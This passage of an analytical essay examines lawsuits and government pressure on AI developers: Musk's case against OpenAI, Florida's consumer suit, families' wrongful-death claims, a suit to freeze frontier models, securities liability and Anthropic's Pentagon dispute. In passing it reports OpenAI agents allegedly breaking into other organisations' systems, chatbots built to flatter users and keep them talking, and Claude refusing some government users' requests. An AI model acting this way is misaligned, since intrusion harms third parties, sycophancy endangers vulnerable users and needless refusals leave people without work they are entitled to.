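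On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to The Decoder, the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, so OpenAI won without any court finding that it had kept to its founding mission.

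Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, when the deadline passed, and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for its answer. A successful appeal would probably only reopen the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

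Filing deadlines make it particularly hard to enforce a mission. Companies tend to abandon missions gradually, so by the time a donor can prove a betrayal, it can easily be too late to sue. OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk had happened before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. But if he had sued in 2019, when OpenAI set up its capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that investors' returns were capped. OpenAI removed that cap only in October 2025, more than a year after he sued.

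The suit made public Brockman's diary, much of the directors' testimony, and the OpenAI founders' emails about beating Google to AGI. Critics, journalists and at least one state have since used this material.

### Why charities answer to attorneys general

A charity's purpose usually benefits an indefinite group, such as the poor or, in OpenAI's case, humanity. No member has a definite share to claim, and if all of them could sue, charities would spend much of their money on lawyers. English law therefore had the Crown's attorney general enforce charitable purposes, and American states gave that job to their own attorneys general. Some states also allow suits by a charity's directors or by donors who reserved the right to sue when they made the gift.

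The attorney general represents the public and can demand documents and ask a court to remove directors or recover assets. If the attorney general decides not to act, or settles for less than critics want, the public usually has no other legal recourse. In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated terms for the restructuring instead of going to court to stop it.

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has this power over its mission. Only its stockholders can sue over the directors' balancing duty. Google DeepMind is part of a conventional company and has neither safeguard.

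### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Attorneys general also enforce consumer law, which applies to any company that sells to the public. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, used it to sue OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, four of them under the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The other six are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

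Several counts are based partly on OpenAI's statements about safety. Under Florida law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI deceived people by presenting safety as a core part of its mission and by implying that ChatGPT had been adequately tested. His fraud count relies partly on the slogan "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default".

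He also accuses OpenAI of breaking more specific commitments:

- OpenAI gave its superintelligence team 1% to 2% of its computing power instead of the promised 20%, mostly on its oldest and worst chips.
- Its Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, but OpenAI tested the model GPT-4o for one week instead of several months so that it could launch a day before Google's competing model. Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time.
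- Before Microsoft invested in 2019, Dario Amodei asked for a term requiring OpenAI to help any project that achieved AGI, even a competitor's. Altman agreed, but the term disappeared as the deal was closing, and he then denied that it had ever existed.

If the last allegation is true, then little more than a year after publishing the Charter, OpenAI's leaders declined to put its promise to assist a rival into a contract. Uthmeier took many of these allegations from a *New Yorker* article based on interviews with people who know Altman.

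The specific promises may also matter less in law than the slogan. Few people choose a chatbot because of how much computing power its maker gives to research on superintelligence, so customers would struggle to show that this pledge misled them and harmed them as a result. A parent, however, might well rely on a claim that the product keeps teenagers safe. Consumer law therefore covers promises that help sell a product, but companies make the commitments that matter most for catastrophic risk mostly to governments, researchers and staff. In the complaint, the broken pledges mainly support the argument that OpenAI was careless.

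Uthmeier uses Altman's warnings in the same way. Under one test, a product's design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The state argues that OpenAI and Altman knew of the dangers, including "the extinction of humanity", and released ChatGPT anyway. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". This is weak evidence about ChatGPT, since he was talking about future systems much more powerful than a chatbot, but it could still influence a jury deciding whether he took danger seriously.

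Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and if a court counted 100,000 separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). His motion cites several incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked or broke into other organisations' systems. It also relies on OpenAI's own support for slowing down: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

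An injunction against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to continue. If they were less careful than OpenAI, Anthropic's argument against stopping unilaterally would apply to the injunction too.

### Families' suits and the safeguards that followed

Relatives of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have brought wrongful-death suits. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam. Other families sued that November. The families typically claim that the company designed the chatbot to agree with users and keep them talking, tested it too little, and gave no warning of the danger. One family alleges that ChatGPT told their son it would alert the authorities if he described an imminent plan to kill himself, but did not alert them.

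Whether a chatbot counts as a product affects what plaintiffs must prove. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas plaintiffs in a negligence suit must prove that it did not. Three suits accuse OpenAI of helping the gunman who attacked Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

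Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and Google, which had licensed its technology, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, in an early ruling on these questions, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

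Both companies changed their products while these suits were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. The suits probably hastened these changes, but they were not the only pressure. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were questioning OpenAI, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children. California's legislature was passing a law on companion chatbots.

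Suits like these can succeed only when someone can show an injury and trace it to a product. If a company skips a test and no one is hurt, no one can sue it for negligence, however large the risk was. A catastrophe could also do far more damage than any developer could pay for, or leave no one alive to sue, so the prospect of damages gives a company too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

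### An attempt to stop development before the harm

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits tried to get around this problem by suing before a catastrophe. They asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits cite past cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' statements that the technology could destroy humanity. They also dispute the replaceability argument, complaining that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

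The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. They name five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). This law fits their purpose because its main remedy is a court order to stop the practice. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under it, though they can recover money that a defendant took from them.

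But private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for campaign groups in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The groups would then have to persuade a judge that building these systems is unlawful or unfair, although no statute prohibits it. California courts sometimes decline to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy. The companies can also argue that the legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose to require safety plans and incident reports instead of banning it.

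The suit will therefore probably not stop frontier development. But it names most of the leading American developers together, so a court order would come closer than Florida's to the joint restraint that Amodei says he wants, though Chinese developers could ignore it. Like a statute, the order would also spare the companies most of the antitrust risk of a voluntary pause.

The companies' warnings would probably matter most on the question of harm. A developer that has told the public its technology might kill everyone would have difficulty denying the danger, but it could still argue, as Amodei does, that the danger would be greater if it stopped building the technology.

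### What investors can sue over

Securities law requires companies to be truthful with investors about anything that would matter to a reasonable investor. It is strictest about the documents a company files to sell shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, Anthropic is liable for any materially false or misleading statement in its registration statement, even if the mistake was innocent. Investors who sue over other statements, such as a blog post or an interview, usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result.

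Safety claims can fall under these rules. In 2010 an explosion killed 29 workers at a mine owned by Massey Energy, which had told investors that safety came first and had reported low accident rates. A federal judge let the investors' suit proceed, and the company's new owner settled it for $265 million. But courts dismiss many suits over general statements of good intentions, reasoning that no sensible investor relies on such "puffery." In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the insurer Cigna partly because its statements about integrity and compliance were too generic.

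Warnings can mislead too. In 2023 another appeals court let investors sue Facebook over its warning that someone might misuse its users' data. The investors alleged that Facebook knew this had already happened. The table applies these principles to four illustrative statements by an AI developer.

| Statement | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Low, unless the company backs it up with facts that turn out to be false |
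| "We will spend 20% of our computing power on safety research" | High if the company never meant to do it, and anyone with the accounts can check |
| "Our models might behave in ways we did not intend" | High if the company knows that they already have |
| "Our models have behaved in ways we did not intend, and may again" | Low, if the company leaves out nothing important |

Under the law, the safest course for a company is therefore to warn honestly, be specific about what has gone wrong, and avoid firm promises about what it will do. Anthropic roughly does this in its prospectus, where it is candid about its models' past misbehaviour but does not say when it would slow down.

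Investors have limited power to enforce even a precise promise. They can sue if a company lied about its plans or conduct, but a company that openly changes its mind has not deceived anyone. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was withdrawing its promise to pause, so an investor who bought shares that November could hardly claim to have relied on the promise. Any damages would compensate investors for losses on their shares, not the people the promise was meant to protect.

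### Safer products and vaguer promises

Litigation seems to push developers to add safeguards against harms that a plaintiff can prove now. The evidence is reasonably good, at least for chatbots and children, because companies made specific changes soon after families sued. It is much less clear how much the suits contributed compared with regulators and bad publicity, and nobody has shown a similar effect on precautions against catastrophe.

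Lawsuits may also discourage companies from making precise promises that someone could quote in court. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Uthmeier points out that OpenAI once described ChatGPT's memory feature as making it "more helpful as you chat" and now says only that it makes answers more relevant and personalised. He does not show that lawyers asked for the change, and the original wording was not a safety promise. Anthropic's use of a separate, weaker document to meet its legal duties is stronger evidence, but the company was responding to legislation rather than lawsuits. Holden Karnofsky said the company gave up its promise to pause because of competition, the difficulty of the safeguards and pressure on staff.

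Vague promises also protect developers less than this theory implies. Florida is suing over OpenAI's very vague statement that safety is core to its mission, though a court may still decide that the statement is too vague to be deceptive.

Lawsuits could also make company leaders less willing to speak openly about danger. Florida and the subscribers who sued over an alleged pact have both used OpenAI's public support for a slowdown against the company. A cautious lawyer would advise Altman to say less in the future. But Amodei, whose company is a defendant in the subscribers' suit, still proposed legal speed limits on AI development in November.

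Legislators can reduce companies' incentive to be vague by requiring them to publish specific commitments. California's SB 53 does this in part by requiring safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about whether a company followed its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also lets each company decide how demanding its framework will be.

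## Government pressure: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US government can put more pressure on a developer than any investor or private plaintiff can, because it is a large customer, sets conditions for its contractors, and can invoke national security. In early 2026 it used all three as leverage against Anthropic, which had refused to lift two limits on military use of its models. The refusal is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer keeping a commitment after officials had told it what the penalties would be.

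### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, under looser terms of use than the public version. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, roughly the use of weapons that choose and attack people without a human decision.

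At first the Pentagon did not object. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, while the two sides discussed a wider deployment, officials demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions and kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration calls the Department of War, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

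Such a clause permits a wide range of uses. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it. Agencies can also buy Americans' location records from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine them into profiles of millions of people. Amodei told the department that existing law did not address what AI had made possible.

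Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would cut it off from the department and its partners and designate it a supply chain risk, a label no one had ever applied to an American company. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without limits.

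Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letters arrived on March 4. That morning the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

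### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which passes the laws that limit them, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But it argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". People who object to AI companies deciding how much risk everyone else should bear have some reason to take this argument seriously.

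Officials also worried that Claude would fail troops in the field. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A unit under attack from a drone swarm could not wait for that. Claude had also refused some requests from government users, including staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that he did not object to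 that use of Claude.

This worry applies to the refusals that developers train into models, which could well come at a bad moment. But the two disputed limits were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. If a commander had broken them, the department would have had a dispute with its supplier, but Claude would have kept working. Deleting the terms would therefore have done little to make Claude more reliable in battle.

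Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that in mass surveillance it might collect far more about Americans than its users intended. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but says only that AI is not *yet* reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A more reliable model could therefore remove its objection to autonomous weapons, while the rights objection to surveillance would remain.

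Anthropic also accepted that the department makes military decisions, and it offered to help move the work to another supplier. This answers much of the argument about elected authority, because the government could still use another company's model for any lawful purpose, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. The answer is weaker once soldiers depend on a particular model, because replacing it takes time, and the department gave itself 180 days to do so.

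### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because Hegseth had issued the designation under two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge under the other statute, along with the challenges to Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

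Lin blocked all three measures on March 26 while the case continued. The government's lawyer had already conceded that Hegseth's order to contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all", according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

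The final rulings came in August and September.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may, among other things, "manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No, according to the majority |
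| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice | The government should have given it first | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but found that it had punished Anthropic for speaking out. Her main evidence was Michael's four-page memo, in which he said the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Officials had also behaved as though they did not fear sabotage. They had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, had kept negotiating after the designation, and were working with the company on Mythos.

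Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But he held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had shown that it could not access a model after delivering it. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. He also thought the president and the secretary, not judges, had to weigh the risks of an overly constrained model against those of an unconstrained one, according to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

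Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering deceptive and subversive acts and not applying to a supplier that openly states its restrictions and keeps to them. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between meeting the secretary's demands and receiving the label.

The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in her statute. They clearly disagree about motive, and officials' own words supported Lin's finding. The majority's reading of the 2018 law is also hard to limit to Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and changes their behaviour with each version. A secretary could apply the same reasoning to any of them. Frazier (2026)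 objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority took key definitions from a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, since it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but other agencies may use it and contractors may buy it for unrelated work.

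### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it had kept similar red lines, but the clause on autonomous weapons applied only where law or department policy already required human control. After criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

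OpenAI also planned to run its own safety filters and keep its models in the cloud, where its staff could monitor them. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to his employees. The department preferred this arrangement even though a supplier that runs live filters has more power to interrupt an operation than one that relies on a contract. This suggests that officials cared at least as much about who appeared to set the terms as about the technical risk.

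Google had once promised more than either company. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had secured a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology when he sold the company to Google, co-wrote a post defending the change, citing global competition for leadership in AI. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly said the models should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gave Google no power to veto lawful decisions.

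### Conviction or corporate form?

Goldblatt argues that the public benefit form can shield a charity's moves toward profit, and also claims that leaders' conviction explains these companies' different choices better than corporate form does. The comparison mostly supports this claim. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar corporate forms but gave opposite answers on consecutive days. Google has a conventional corporate form but kept a broader pledge for more than six years. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic's trustees had any part in the refusal.

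But conviction is an empty explanation if the refusal is the only evidence for it. In Amodei's case there is some independent evidence, because he had published warnings about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons before the ultimatum, and his private emails to Michael made the same arguments as his public statements. Conviction explains Google's history less well. Google's pledge owed much to pressure from staff, and one of the people who announced its end had once fought for something similar, so either his conviction changed or competition outweighed it.

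Employees' convictions matter less when leaders don't share them. OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), while their employers served the Pentagon. Anthropic's corporate form may still have given its directors some extra legal cover, though a conventional board could probably have defended the same decision as good for the brand. Goldblatt's claim is plausible but unproven, since there are only three companies to compare. If it is right, limits that rest on leaders' convictions may not last after those leaders leave.

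### What the refusal cost

In its March filings, Anthropic said it had expected its government business to be worth several hundred million dollars a year in 2026 and billions a year within five years. It warned that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had asked about the risks of working with it, and deals worth hundreds of millions were delayed.

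The table compares these figures with Anthropic's revenue. In February the company reported annualized revenue of about $14 billion. By the third quarter, its quarterly revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized. The filings give no exact amounts for the last two rows, so the table uses assumed values of $500 million and $3 billion.

| Possible loss | Amount per year | Share of February rate | Share of third-quarter rate |
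|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | $100 million | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| All expected government business | $500 million | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| The full penalties | $3 billion | 21% | 4.4% |

The February column better shows how much courage the decision took. Anthropic was risking its reputation among investors and perhaps a fifth of its revenue, and it could not know that a judge would block the broadest penalties within a month.

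The loss was probably much smaller than the company feared. Anthropic needed to show serious harm to win an injunction, which gave it a reason to estimate high. The refusal also attracted customers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. In September, Reuters reported that the company still estimated its lost business in the billions. Anthropic's rapid growth shows that it could afford to refuse, but the estimate could still be right, since revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

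### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic could refuse to sell to the Pentagon, but the government did not need the company's consent to impose export controls. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used those controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government their strongest models before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

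Within four months, one part of the government had punished Anthropic for limiting its models and another had taken two of them off the market. People who worry about catastrophe have some reason to favor the second intervention, because a government can stop every developer at once and no company can do that alone. At first, however, the June order applied only to Anthropic.

Officials with this much discretion can also use it for other purposes. A developer that needs informal permission for each release has a strong reason to avoid criticising the officials who grant it or refusing them a contract. Clear published rules, with a right of appeal, would make it harder for officials to use safety powers as leverage in a dispute like the one over Claude.

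### Why this limit held when the pause commitment did not

On February 24, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Two days later the company accepted a serious loss to keep two contract terms. The same leaders made both decisions, so conviction alone cannot explain why they gave up the promise but held to the contract terms.

Part of the explanation is that a long pause would have threatened Anthropic's place at the frontier, whereas the contract limits put some revenue at risk but let it go on training and selling its strongest models. The limits were also simple to keep, since Anthropic only had to decline two uses, while some of the safeguards it needed to avoid a pause may have been impossible to build.

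The limits were also easier to defend in public than the pause. Most people can understand a refusal to help build weapons that kill without human control, while the pause depended on disputed thresholds in a long policy document. Anthropic could revise that document in its own time, but the ultimatum over the limits came with a deadline. If Anthropic had given in, everyone would have seen it, and the company might have lost the trust of the staff and customers who had chosen it for its principles.

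Anthropic's two decisions are hard to reconcile under the replaceability argument. It gave up the pause partly because rivals would carry on without it. Hegseth had told it that rivals would also carry on supplying the Pentagon, and OpenAI took the work within hours. By the same reasoning, refusing the Pentagon should have seemed almost pointless. Instead, Anthropic told the court that removing the limits would "undercut Anthropic's core identity", which is close to Bernard Williams's point about George and the weapons laboratory.

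Anthropic could answer that the refusal also had good effects, since it forced a public argument about military AI and led to two court rulings on how far the government can go. But a pause by a leading developer might have started a public argument too, and Anthropic judged that a pause would achieve too little. The company seems willing to give up revenue on principle, whatever its rivals do, but it has not yet shown that it would give up its position in the race.
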